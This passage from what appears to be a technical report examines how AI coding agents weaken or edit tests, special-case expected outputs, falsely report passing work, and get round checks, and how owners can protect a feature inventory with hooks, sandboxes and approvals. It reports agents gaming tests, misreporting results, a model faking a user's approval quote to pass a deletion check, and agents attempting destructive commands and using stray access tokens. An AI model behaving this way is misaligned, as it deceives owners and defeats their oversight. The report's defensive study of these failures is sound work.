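| Deletes the entry for `--dry-run` | It lost the entry while reformatting the file, or thought the owner had already dropped the flag | It saw the flag's test fail, deleted the entry and didn't report the deletion |
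| Weakens the wording from "every file" to "files" | The old wording was wrong, or the owner asked for the change | The new wording permits exactly the fault that the agent has just introduced |
| Marks a feature as passing without a check | It checked an earlier version or misread the output | The log shows no run of the check, or the last run failed |
| Weakens the test | The test was faulty, or the owner had agreed to change the entry | The entry is unchanged, the old test fails on the edited program and the new one passes |
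| Never updates the entry | It never opened the inventory | It read the entry, changed the behaviour and reported that the inventory was up to date |

An agent can mark a feature as passing only in a list that stores results, such as Anthropic's list of features to build. Abdo and Brom's orchestrator did something similar when it ran a script to change a logged stop into a pass.

An agent can weaken a test without editing the test's code. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) puts changes to snapshot files, sample data and expected outputs in the same category of tampering as changes to assertions, the lines of a test that state what must be true.

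An entry that nobody updated is the weakest evidence of a quiet edit, because agents often don't look at a file unless something directs them to it. Dhuri, whose experiment is described next, cites a study in which agents that weren't reminded to look opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

Judging by the diff alone can also make a disclosed edit look concealed. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tasks in which one test contradicted another. When the instructions didn't forbid editing tests, the model changed the contradictory test in 9 of 12 runs and reported the task as done. A label based only on the model's actions counted all nine as false reports, but the model had mentioned the edit every time. In at least one report, though, it said it had "fixed a typo in the regression test", and an owner reading that might not realise that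 a requirement had changed.

### Test edits during ordinary work

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents ordinary three-step programming tasks in small web applications, each with about 60 to 125 lines of main code. Claude Code worked on 20 applications, and Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) worked on about 12 each. Each agent worked under three conditions: with no rules file, with a 278-word file of coding rules, and with a neutral file of about the same length. Dhuri turned off the agents' permission requests and scored their work with hidden tests.

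In 445 of the 504 steps, the agents edited test files. That was expected, because the tasks asked for new tests. Dhuri therefore screened the edits for three narrower signs of tampering:

| Sign | Steps |
|---|---|
| The agent removed an assertion from an existing test file | 45 |
| The agent added a marker that makes a test be skipped | 0 |
| The agent's version passed its tests, but the original tests failed | 0 |

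The agents removed 101 assertion lines in those 45 steps. Claude Code removed assertion lines in 15 of 180 steps, Codex CLI in 12 of 108, Gemini CLI in 13 of 108 and OpenCode in 5 of 108. Dhuri doesn't judge whether the removals were legitimate. Some may be rewordings, since a diff shows a changed line as one removed and one added.

The third sign, an original test failing while the agent's version passes, matters most because it would appear if an agent had removed an assertion to hide something it had broken. It never appeared, so there is no evidence that agents concealed damage to behaviour the original tests covered. A true rate of up to about 0.6% per step could still produce no cases in 504 steps, and the limit is somewhat higher because each set of three steps built on the same code.

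Removing an assertion can do harm later. Suppose `--dry-run` works and an agent deletes the line in `test_dry_run` that confirms the destination is empty. If another agent's edit a month later makes the flag copy a file, no test fails. Comparing the old and new assertions after the first edit reveals the loss, but running the original tests doesn't, because the program still passes them.

Dhuri also found little sign of agents claiming results they hadn't checked. Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 of their steps. (The commands of the other two agents were not available for this count.)

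### Which written rules the agents broke

Two of Dhuri's coding rules conflicted. One required the agents to implement exactly what each task specified, and the other required certain requests to carry a key so that the program could recognise repeats and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Three agents followed the task. Codex CLI applied the key rule to requests that weren't in the task, and its average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it.

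In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules file, Codex CLI reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed because they sent the key. Dhuri accepts that this reading of the rule was defensible, so these cases are better evidence of a badly written rule than of dishonesty. An inventory entry that two agents can read differently would cause the same problem.

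In a separate set of runs, Dhuri tempted three agents to cross explicit boundaries, such as calling a destructive command. With the rules file in place, agents made forbidden requests in 2 of the 45 runs where a filter checked for them. Both runs were OpenCode's, and the filter blocked the requests. In one, the agent tried a destructive command seven times, then noted in its report that the rules file required a second person's confirmation, which it didn't have. The rules file did help, however. Without it, OpenCode found and used an access token in all five runs where one was left accessible. With it, OpenCode tried to use a token once, and the filter blocked the attempt.

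These numbers are small, and Dhuri ran each combination only once. But they suggest that an instruction such as "never edit the inventory" would usually work but sometimes fail.

### When no honest solution can pass

Agents behave worse when they can't succeed honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created such situations by altering the tests in two established sets of programming tasks. Its "one-off" tasks changed one expected result to contradict the written specification, and its "conflicting" tasks added a test that contradicted an existing one. Agents had instructions to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so they could pass only by breaking those instructions.

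GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9% of those based on short, self-contained problems. On the conflicting tasks from real projects, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%.

The agents edited the tests, wrote a special case for the tested input, redefined "equals" so that every comparison succeeded, or counted calls to return different outputs for the same input. On the conflicting tasks from real projects, Claude models edited the tests in more than 79% of the runs that passed. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for instance, reversed a test that required two items to be different so that it required them to be the same, and added a comment justifying the change. OpenAI's models used all four methods.

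An owner can't count on a second model to catch these edits. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 detected 86–89% of the cheating on the short problems, but only 42–65% on the real projects. Some agents gave persuasive excuses. Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task had told it to replace, and the checking model accepted its justification of "backward compatibility". An agent could defend a weakened inventory entry in the same way.

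All of these models are now more than a year old. Results for 2026 models vary widely. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. In November 2026, Ghosh reported much lower rates for two of three newer Claude models on the short problems from ImpossibleBench:

| Model | Impossible tasks passed | Share |
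|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 180 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 180 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 120 | 1.7% |

Haiku is the smallest of the three and Opus the largest, so cheating didn't simply rise or fall with size. All of these passes came from one-off tasks, where Sonnet's rate was 43%.

### What instructions change

Clearer instructions reduced cheating in every comparison below, but by very different amounts. The figures can't be compared across rows because the tasks and instructions differ.

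| Model | Tasks | Looser or no extra instruction | Stricter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short problems, conflicting tests | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | Short problems, conflicting tests | More than 85% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | Real projects, conflicting tests | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Real projects, conflicting tests | 55% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's impossible problems | 45.0% | 37.5% |
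| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's impossible problems | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Short problems, one wrong test | 37% | 2% |

On the short problems, even the loosest instructions from Zhong and colleagues included "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS". That prohibition alone left the agent with no acceptable way to finish if a test was wrong. The stricter version added that the agent should then stop and explain, and should not adapt the code to pass the test.

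When agents could end a task by flagging it for a person, the cheating rate on the conflicting tasks from real projects fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Similarly, an inventory that allows declared removals lets an agent that can't keep `--dry-run` say so instead of weakening the entry.

For Sonnet 5.5, the stricter instruction in the table was a single sentence telling it not to write special cases for tests. Ghosh also tried sentences that didn't prohibit anything. Out of 60 tasks, Sonnet cheated on 22 with no added sentence, 8 when told that an AI would review the session, 6 when told that a person would, and 6 when told only "This session is recorded." None of these added sentences noticeably reduced its success on the tasks it could solve honestly.

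### A false entry with an intact list and test

The three newer Claude models could edit the tests, but every run in which they cheated relied on special-case code, and none left an edited test behind. The tasks were short problems in which a special case may take only one line, so these runs don't show that newer models would leave the tests alone in a larger project.

Code that special-cases a test is hard to catch with an inventory because it involves none of the five edits to the list or its tests. An agent could make `--dry-run` print only the three paths that `test_dry_run` expects. The entry would keep its wording and the base-branch test would pass, but users would have no preview of their own files. In an extreme case from *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of building the software. The owner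 could make special-casing harder by having the test create files with random names, so that the agent can't know the expected output in advance.

Agents in SpecBench also built features that passed their individual tests but failed to share information with one another. An inventory with one test per entry can miss this failure. For example, `run` and `restore` might each pass alone even though `restore` can't read the backups that `run` makes. At least some entries need a test that uses several features together.

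Ghosh's results suggest another easy precaution, which is to ask the agent in every pull request what it changed in the entries and tests, and why. Sonnet and Opus cheated in 52 runs across the versions of the experiment and never mentioned it while working, when they usually wrote nothing at all. But when Ghosh asked for a final report on what the agent had changed, why, and what the user should know, the report disclosed the special case in every cheating run, including Haiku's three. Ghosh asked only after the agent had passed, so it is unknown whether agents would disclose as much if the answer could block the merge.

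A longer series of failed attempts predicted cheating no better than chance. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test.

### False claims in the companies' own tests

A system card is a company's report on a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes results from an automatic classifier that searched training episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of tasks, the classifier flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, compared with 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

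Anthropic also counted episodes in which a model obtained answers or hidden tests from outside the task and earned a reward by doing so. The rate on a large group of coding tasks was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for earlier models. Recent models attempted this in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes on the tasks they had in common. Neither measure includes altered tests.

During Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1, a check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model satisfied it with a quotation the user had never written. Anthropic found this kind of workaround in less than 0.01% of the activity it monitored, but the incident shows why an agent should leave an inventory's approval field empty.

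OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra, for example by reporting checks it hadn't made. In another test, which is closer to a rule against editing a file, agents met a barrier such as a refusal of access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks from its own staff. Serious misbehaviour was very rare for both models in these simulations, and Astra had about half as many cases as Sol.

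The measured rate can depend more on the test than on the model. Sonnet 4.6 had a rate of 0.46% in Anthropic's training episodes. But Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) says an earlier Anthropic card reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its code 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5. The second test was presumably designed to elicit dishonesty, since Sonnet 4.6's rate was so much higher.

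### Why ordinary and impossible tasks give different answers

In Dhuri's tasks, an agent could nearly always succeed by doing the work. Without a rules file, the agents passed 98.2% of the hidden tests, so they had little to gain from tampering. In an impossible task, cheating is the only way to pass. ImpossibleBench therefore measures what an agent does once honest success is out of reach, and not how often that happens. If agents cheat only in that situation, the two quantities combine simply:

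**share of edits with cheating = share of edits with no honest way to pass × share of those in which the agent cheats**

Suppose that in 2% of edits to the backup program, the request conflicts with an entry, and that the agent cheats in 20% of those cases. It would cheat in 0.4% of all edits, or one in 250. The 2% and 20% are invented, and no study seems to have measured the first. The example shows how a model can cheat on a fifth of impossible tasks and still appear honest in almost all of 504 ordinary steps.

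Some conflicts arise unintentionally. In Ghosh's experiment, one of the supposedly sound tasks had a test that contradicted the task description, and in three runs agents made their code fit the test. The request for a parsing library that can't handle `--exclude` twice would also create a conflict if the inventory entry promised that the option could be repeated. The inventory and its tests need the closest review for requests like these.

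## Restricting who can change the inventory

An owner can protect the inventory in several ways, from a one-sentence instruction to a master copy the agent has no permission to change. Stronger protections stop more unapproved edits, but they take more work to set up and can block edits the owner would want.

| Protection | What it stops | What still gets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Most edits by agents that read and follow it | Edits by an agent that misses, misreads or ignores it | Almost none, unless the wording is unclear |
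| Structured file format | Some accidental rewriting | Any deliberate edit | A file that is less pleasant to read |
| Hook that refuses edits | Edits made with the tools it covers | Edits by other routes, and all edits if the hook fails | Set-up and testing for each harness |
| Required approval by a named owner | Unapproved changes to the base branch | Changes the owner approves without reading | The owner's time, and delays |
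| Master copy the agent can't write to | All direct edits by the agent | Bad proposals that the owner approves | A separate process for updating the list |

### Instructions and file formats

Agents usually follow a rule such as "never edit the inventory", but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the rule itself. Dhuri reports that the experiment can't show whether a rules file changes what agents do at a boundary, because of an error in how it was run. The drop in OpenCode's use of access tokens, described earlier, may therefore have had another cause.

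A structured format such as JSON makes careless overwriting less likely but doesn't prevent edits. It also lets a script reject an inventory with a missing field or a duplicate identifier. The script will still accept an entry that an agent has weakened from "every file" to "files", because both are valid text.

### Hooks that refuse edits

A hook is a small program that the harness runs before or after an agent's action. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, includes one that protects chosen files:

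1. Before Claude edits a file, Claude Code gives the hook the file's path.
2. The hook compares the path with a list of protected names.
3. If it finds a match, it refuses the edit and sends Claude a message explaining why.

For the backup program, the protected names would include the inventory, its end-to-end tests and the hook's settings. The message could include the location where the agent can write a proposal instead.

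A hook works even if the agent has forgotten the rule. But Anthropic warns that this one covers only Claude's editing tools, and that Claude can still change protected files in other ways.

### Rebuild Dossier

*Rebuild Dossier* (Fawcett, 2026) describes a tool that extracts an existing application's interface, locks that description, and has a coding agent rebuild the application from it. Fawcett tested hooks on the locked description.

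In October 2026, Fawcett corrected the report's central claim, saying it was wrong to call the rules "mechanically enforced". One rule forbade the agent to build any part of the application that had no test. The tool's hook for enforcing it crashed every time it ran, and the harness let the edit go ahead. No released version enforced the rule until 22 September 2026. Every refusal in the report came from a separate hook that Fawcett had written for the evaluation, which was also incomplete.

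The original claim came from rebuilding a small personal website. The locked description covered eight pages, only two of which had tests. A hook ran the tests after each edit, but the rule against building untested pages was only a written instruction. Claude Sonnet, the stronger model, built the two tested pages and pointed out the other six. Claude Haiku, the weaker one, passed the same tests but built all eight pages and reported finding no ambiguities.

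Fawcett concluded that the weaker model had followed the rules enforced by hooks and broken the one that was only written down. The corrections don't withdraw the observation about the written rule. The conclusion about hooks has less support, because a model can pass tests without a hook to run them. The surviving records also don't show how many attempts each model made.

In 12 later rebuilds with either six or 19 forbidden pages, no agent tried to build a forbidden page, whether the evaluation's hook was enforcing the rule or only logging. Fawcett then told agents to attempt forbidden edits in four trials. The hook blocked two of the edits and missed the other two.

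The hook also left the tests unprotected. In one rebuild, an agent with three failing tests loosened their checks to accept a 1 where the limit had been 0. The tests still failed, but the case shows why a hook that protects the inventory should also protect its tests.

**A crashed hook can look the same as one that found nothing to refuse.** Fawcett made one of the tool's hooks record each time it ran. In three rebuilds of a large shopping application, Fawcett checked for this record every 20 seconds and found that the hook had never run. The owner of the backup program could also test the hook by telling an agent to edit the inventory and confirming that the hook refuses the edit.

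The locked description may have helped more than its enforcement. One model needed four attempts to produce three valid rebuilds of the shopping application, whether the hook was on or off. With neither the description nor the hook, it needed 17. However, in that last case the model had the broader task of working from the whole original program, and technical breakdowns ended some attempts, so the description may not account for all of the difference.

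### When the rule-breaking agent passed

In another pair of rebuilds, Fawcett withheld one test from the agents. The agent that followed the rule against building pages without a visible test failed the withheld test. The other agent built pages ahead of the tests and passed every test. According to the corrections, the report had also mixed up the two set-ups, and the agent that broke the rule was the one whose hook was enforcing the rules.

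The logs no longer exist, so the cause is uncertain. The rule-breaking agent may have passed because it had built a page that only the withheld test checked. But Fawcett later found that the error message from this kind of test contained the expected text, so running the test could reveal the answer. In a follow-up with nine usable runs, all seven agents that ran the withheld test at least five times passed it, and the two that ran it once failed.

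This pair is therefore poor evidence that breaking the rules produces better software. It does show that obeying edit restrictions and delivering a working program are separate achievements. An owner who locks the inventory still has to test the program, and should hide the detailed results of any secret tests from the agent.

Fawcett's revised paper, under review for a 2027 conference, adds a preregistered study of 30 rebuilds. The study's results don't seem to be public yet. The existing evidence comes from small trials that Fawcett ran, mostly on personal projects or applications built for them.

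### Approval by a named owner

Code hosting services can require a named person's approval before anyone merges a change to particular files. The agent can still edit its own copy of the inventory, but the edit can't reach the base branch without that approval. This protection works whichever harness the agent uses, while hooks depend on the harness. Fawcett had to write a separate version for OpenCode, which doesn't run Claude Code's hooks.

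The rule should also cover the tests, the merge check's script and the file that names the owners. Otherwise, an agent could leave the inventory alone but weaken the check that uses it. The agent also needs its own account, without the right to approve or merge, to prevent what happened at the startup mentioned earlier, where an agent approved changes through the tech lead's account.

The named person should know how people use the feature. A reviewer who has never run a nightly backup may see no harm in changing exit code 2.

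### A master copy the agent can't write to

An owner can make the inventory read-only on the computer where the agent works. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system applies to every command Claude Code runs and to any program those commands start. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a beta feature of Codex that can let commands write to a project while keeping one folder inside it read-only, so they can't create, change, rename or delete anything in that folder.

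These limits cover more ways of changing the inventory than a hook on the editing tools does, but they need careful set-up. Some programs don't work inside Anthropic's sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although a setting can make it stop instead. Claude's built-in editing tools follow separate permission rules, so the owner has to restrict those tools too.

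It is safer to keep the master copy on a server where the agent's account has read-only access. Wrong settings on the agent's computer then can't let the agent change the master, and the merge check reads its entries from the server. The agent proposes changes in its pull request instead of editing the inventory, and a script with its own account applies the approved ones.

### From a proposal to an updated list

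If agents couldn't change the inventory, it would soon be out of date. An agent that added `--encrypt` couldn't list it, and an agent that found a wrong entry couldn't correct it. An agent given a request that conflicted with an entry would also have no honest way to finish, as in the experiments with impossible tasks.

A change to the backup program's inventory could go through these steps:

1. The agent reads the master inventory and writes a proposal to add, modify or remove an entry. The proposal gives the entry's identifier, the new wording and the reason.
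2. The agent puts the proposal in the same pull request as the code.
3. A script confirms that the entry exists, or that a new entry's identifier is unused. It then applies the proposal to a temporary copy of the inventory and runs the merge check, with that copy as the agent's version.
4. The owner approves or rejects the exact text.
5. If the owner approves, the script updates the master and merges the code in one operation, recording who approved the change and when. If either part fails, it cancels both.
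6. If the owner rejects the proposal, the master stays as it was. The agent restores the feature, and the script saves the owner's reason so that the next agent doesn't make the same proposal.

The instructions for this process have to be clear about what the agent may do while it waits. In one of Fawcett's rebuilds, GPT-6 Astra built one part of the application and stopped, because it interpreted an instruction about the order of work as forbidding any progress while a test was failing. In a later randomised test, it stopped in all five runs with the original wording, all five with a rewording that didn't clarify the point, and none of the five with a clearer version. "Wait for approval" could cause the same problem, so a better instruction would be "Continue with work that doesn't depend on the proposal".

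### What the owner needs to see

With the master protected, the main remaining risk is that the owner approves a bad proposal. The owner needs to see the old and new wording together, along with the result of the old test on the edited program. A script should produce this view, since an agent's summary could leave out the part that matters:

```text
BK-04: --dry-run                             Proposed change: MODIFY

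Old wording:     prints the path of every file that a backup would copy
New wording:     prints the paths of files that a backup would copy
Old test:        FAILED on the edited program (2 of 3 paths printed)
Agent's reason:  "Simplifies the wording"
```

Comparing the new wording with the failed test makes it clear that the agent changed the inventory entry to match a bug, even though the wording looks harmless by itself.

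The view should also show who may depend on the feature and what the agent hasn't checked. It belongs at the top of the pull request, because reviewers in the experiment on file order found fewer defects in the last file than in the first.

These restrictions don't help if the owner approves changes without reading them. Anthropic's sandboxing guide warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" pay less attention to what they approve. The guide gives no figures, so it can't be used to estimate how many bad inventory changes an owner would approve.

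Asking the owner for approval less often should help. A code change that leaves every entry intact and passes the old tests doesn't need the owner's special approval. Anthropic's Claude Code team does something similar. Willison (2026), writing about a conversation with two members of the team, reports that an AI tool now lands 65% of its product engineering pull requests, while people still review critical changes. A project could sensibly treat removing or weakening a promise to users as a critical change.

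A larger project could occasionally submit a proposal that reviewers should reject, such as the weakened entry above, to measure whether they read proposals. The share of these test proposals they reject would be roughly equivalent to a mutation score for human review. The script must be unable to apply the test proposals, in case somebody approves one.

### Review by a second model

A second model can read every proposal and diff before the owner does. The main argument for using one is that agents judge their own work poorly. Prabaker and Wilson say that an agent asked to review its own pull request often approves work that needs more work. Fawcett cites a study of software modernisation in which self-review accepted, without flagging them, 31.7% of the cases where the program's meaning had drifted.

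Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the agent that wrote the code critical of its own work. The evaluator used the game-making program as a person would and described faults specifically enough for the other agent to fix them. According to Prabaker, the unit tests missed one of these faults, which could have broken the program in use.

The *Agent development model*, the working rules of the software project zmNinjaNg, assigns each review to an agent that didn't write the code. At milestones, different models also recheck each other's claims. In one case, Claude Fable used four checking agents and reran the automatic checks to review 15 commits that Claude Opus had already reviewed.

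The objection is that the second model may share the first one's errors. Fable and Opus come from the same company and may have learned similar habits. If the owner's request is ambiguous, both models may misread it in the same way, and the reviewer will then find that the code does what it expected. The effect on the share of mistakes the reviewer misses is easy to calculate:

**share missed = s + (1 − s) × m**

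Here *s* is the share of the first model's mistakes that the reviewer also makes, and *m* is the share of the remaining mistakes that it overlooks. Suppose *m* is 20%. Out of 100 mistakes, the reviewer misses 20 if it shares none of them and 60 if it shares half (the 50 shared mistakes plus 10 of the other 50). These numbers are invented, and the accounts above include no measurements of *s*.

Anthropic's evaluator tended to be generous towards work by other language models. Early versions found real problems, then found reasons to approve the work anyway. The evaluator became reasonably strict only after several rounds of changes to its instructions, and it still missed some bugs. But models don't always make the same mistakes. None of the other models Fawcett tested needed a clearer version of the instruction that stopped GPT-6 Astra, so another model might have caught that misreading.

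Using a model from a different company may reduce the overlap, but it can't remove errors that come from an ambiguous request. The reviewer therefore needs evidence that neither model produced, such as the owner's approved entry and the result of its old test. Fawcett cites a similar argument by Zietsman, who considers AI review circular unless it has a specification that a computer can run.

The reviewer should report problems without changing the code. In AgentModernize, an earlier system that Fawcett describes, a model rewrote code when checks failed. The rewrites improved some programs, but in one scenario the match with the original behaviour fell from 75.8% to 12.1%.

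An owner could let the second model send a proposal back but not approve one. If both models made the same mistake, the proposal would then still reach the owner, along with the old wording and the test result. Anthropic found that its evaluator added little on tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 could already do reliably alone, so it makes sense for the second model to examine pull requests that propose to remove or modify an entry more carefully than other edits.

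## Costs, upkeep and outdated entries

The owner of an inventory has to write it, update it and review changes to it, and pays for the tokens whenever an agent reads it. Outdated entries are a further problem because agents will try to make the code match them.

### Writing and updating the list

If each entry takes ten minutes to describe, link to a test and confirm, the backup program's six entries take an hour, and a program with 150 features takes 25 hours. The ten minutes is a guess, and features that still need a test take longer. An agent can draft the entries, but the owner has to decide which ones are promises.

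The list can also grow gradually. When a change adds requirements to a part of the program that has no specification yet, OpenSpec creates one from those requirements. Refactoring adds no requirements, so if an agent deletes `--dry-run` while tidying the option parser, the option might still have no entry. The owner could avoid this by listing the features of each part before asking an agent to reorganise that part.

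If only two of a week's twenty pull requests change an entry, and the owner spends five minutes on each, upkeep takes ten minutes a week. Those numbers are invented too, and a project that changes its features daily would spend much more time on it.

### What agents pay to read instructions

Researchers have measured the cost of a related file, the instruction file that many projects keep for agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness gives this file to the agent at the start of every session. It typically explains how to build and test the program and which coding conventions to follow.

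*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. The agents did each task with no instruction file, with the developers' own file, and with an agent-generated file. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4% and the generated files lowered it by 2%, but neither change was statistically significant. Both kinds of file raised costs, by roughly 20% overall. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the developers' files raised the average cost of a task from $1.15 to $1.30.

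Reading the files was only part of this cost, since the developers' files averaged just 641 words. Agents also followed the instructions, ran more tests and searched more of the code. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that the cost depends on how much work an instruction asks for. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that a short project-specific command may prevent enough failed exploration to offset its own cost.

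Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found that instruction files made no measurable difference to success in 288 runs on 17 tasks, although with so few tasks the experiment could have missed even a large effect. One project's file may have saved time by warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With this warning, Claude ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and the average attempt took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. Khatri treats this result as exploratory because it comes from a few tasks and a later analysis.

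These experiments provide little evidence on whether an inventory protects old features. Khatri scored each attempt with the test files from the developers' own change, which would miss most damage elsewhere in the program. Gloaguen and colleagues also ran existing tests but combined the results for old and new behaviour in one success rate.

The findings on cost carry over better. An agent told to check all 150 entries itself would probably do so, at some expense, but a merge check can run the same tests without a model. The full entry for `--dry-run` shown earlier has about 70 words, so 150 such entries would exceed 10,000 words, about 16 times as many as the average instruction file in the experiment. It would be cheaper to tell the agent where the inventory is and have it search for the entries on the code it is about to edit.

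### Entries that nobody wants any more

If an entry has a test and stops being true, the merge check will fail. The check can't detect an entry that is still true but no longer wanted. Suppose the backup program can restore backups made by version 1, and the last user with such a backup deleted it two years ago. The entry for this feature is still active and its test passes, so every agent that edits `restore` has to keep the old format working.

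An outdated entry without a test can lead an agent to restore old behaviour. If the owner changes an exit code from 2 to 3 by hand and forgets to update the inventory, an agent may read the entry, treat the program as faulty and change the code back. Any script that the owner has updated to expect 3 will then fail.

Agents have made similar mistakes with outdated instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and the code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI each added a feature to every project. They followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those.

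Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness, which presents the file as instructions and the code as tool output, and to training, which teaches models to prioritize instructions. They added one sentence telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewrites stopped.

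That rule would defeat the purpose of an inventory. An agent that found `--dry-run` missing would conclude that the entry was out of date, when an earlier agent had broken the program. But an agent that always followed the inventory would restore the wrong exit code. It is safer for the agent to report the disagreement and let the owner decide. Agents can probably do this reliably, since they reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs with the added sentence.

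Without such an instruction, outdated text tends to stay. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three real outdated instructions and had two Claude models fix bugs in the same projects, for 732 runs in total. One instruction told agents to run tests in a folder that had moved. Agents tried the old folder in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the first check of the fix ran no tests. Sonnet needed 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the instruction was correct.

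The agents still fixed nearly every bug, so the owner couldn't tell from success rates that anything was wrong. The agents didn't correct an instruction file in any of the 732 runs, although the tasks hadn't asked them to. They never used another outdated instruction, about where some code was, because no task required it. An unwanted entry may therefore do no harm for months, until somebody asks for work on that feature.

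A wrong entry can also be worse than a missing one. Mehtiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents chose the better way of writing code in 100% of cases when a written standard recommended it, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard recommended the worse way. The owner could record in each entry when somebody last confirmed that people still want the feature, and have a script list the entries with the oldest dates once a year.

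### SpecPath: cancelled and replaced requirements

Entries can also go out of date because the owner cancels a request and the agent has to work out from a long conversation what still applies. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecPath*, tested this with five tasks taken from real pull requests. They wrote several conversations for each task, all ending with the same requirements:

- **Direct:** the user states the final requirements once.
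- **Duplicate:** the user states them and then repeats them.
- **Split:** the user gives them over several messages.
- **Override:** the user asks for something else first, then replaces it.
- **Cancellation:** the user adds a temporary requirement, then withdraws it.

Two further versions controlled for wording and length. The agent read the whole conversation before writing any code and always started from a fresh copy of the project. Wu and colleagues ran seven models in two harnesses, three times each, for a planned total of 1,470 runs.

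On average, the route made almost no difference. Agents met the final requirements in 78.8% of runs on the direct route and 78.7% of runs on the other four routes. But the successes didn't always come from the same combinations of task, model and harness. In 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded on the direct route and had usable results for all four others, it failed on at least one of the others.

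| History | Failures in the 100 cases |
|---|---|
| Duplicate | 19 |
| Cancellation | 13 |
| Split | 11 |
| Override | 8 |

Some agents failed more than one history, so the rows add up to more than 35. The tests check only the final requirements, and an agent can fail them for different reasons, so the 13 cancellation failures don't show how often agents kept cancelled behaviour, and the split failures don't show how often they forgot an early requirement. In one override run, the agent did keep the old behaviour. The user had replaced the rule for handling a missing required password or key, but the program still followed the earlier rule.

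Chance may explain much of the 35%. An agent that fails each attempt 10% of the time, regardless of the history, would fail at least one of four attempts about 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Wu and colleagues didn't measure how often agents failed when given the direct request four more times. Repeating the requirements caused the most failures, which also makes it hard to attribute the failures to cancellations in particular.

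One proposal is for an agent to list each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled in a "contract ledger" before it edits. The ledger is similar to a feature inventory, but its proposers haven't tested whether it helps.

### Requirements that build up

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about lost behaviour. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, has 61 tasks from 34 projects. Each task develops one feature in two to eight stages, and every requirement stays in force until the end. Twelve models attempted all the tasks in three ways.

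| How the agent receives the task | Runs that meet every requirement |
|---|---|
| All requirements at the start | 40.3% |
| Requirements in stages | 51.6% |
| Requirements in stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

When the agent was given failure reports, 11.4% of requirements that had been working failed at a later check. The agent had received all the requirements in the same conversation, so giving an agent a list doesn't guarantee that it will keep everything on it working. Somebody still has to test the entries after each edit. The benchmark can't show how often agents leave cancelled behaviour in place, because none of its requirements are ever cancelled.

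Rejecting a faulty change doesn't guarantee a quick repair. When a stage failed and the agent received a report, it met all the requirements within two further attempts in only 15.4% of cases. Allowing these reports raised token use (the amount of text the models read and wrote) by 47.2%. An inventory check that rejects a pull request may create a lot of extra work, which the owner should budget for.

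### Would good tests be enough?

One objection is that a project with good tests doesn't need a separate feature list. If `test_dry_run` exists and nobody can delete it unnoticed, the merge check will catch the loss of the dry-run flag. Xu and Wu's results support this, since the restored original tests exposed 17 of Codex's 20 rewrites without one.

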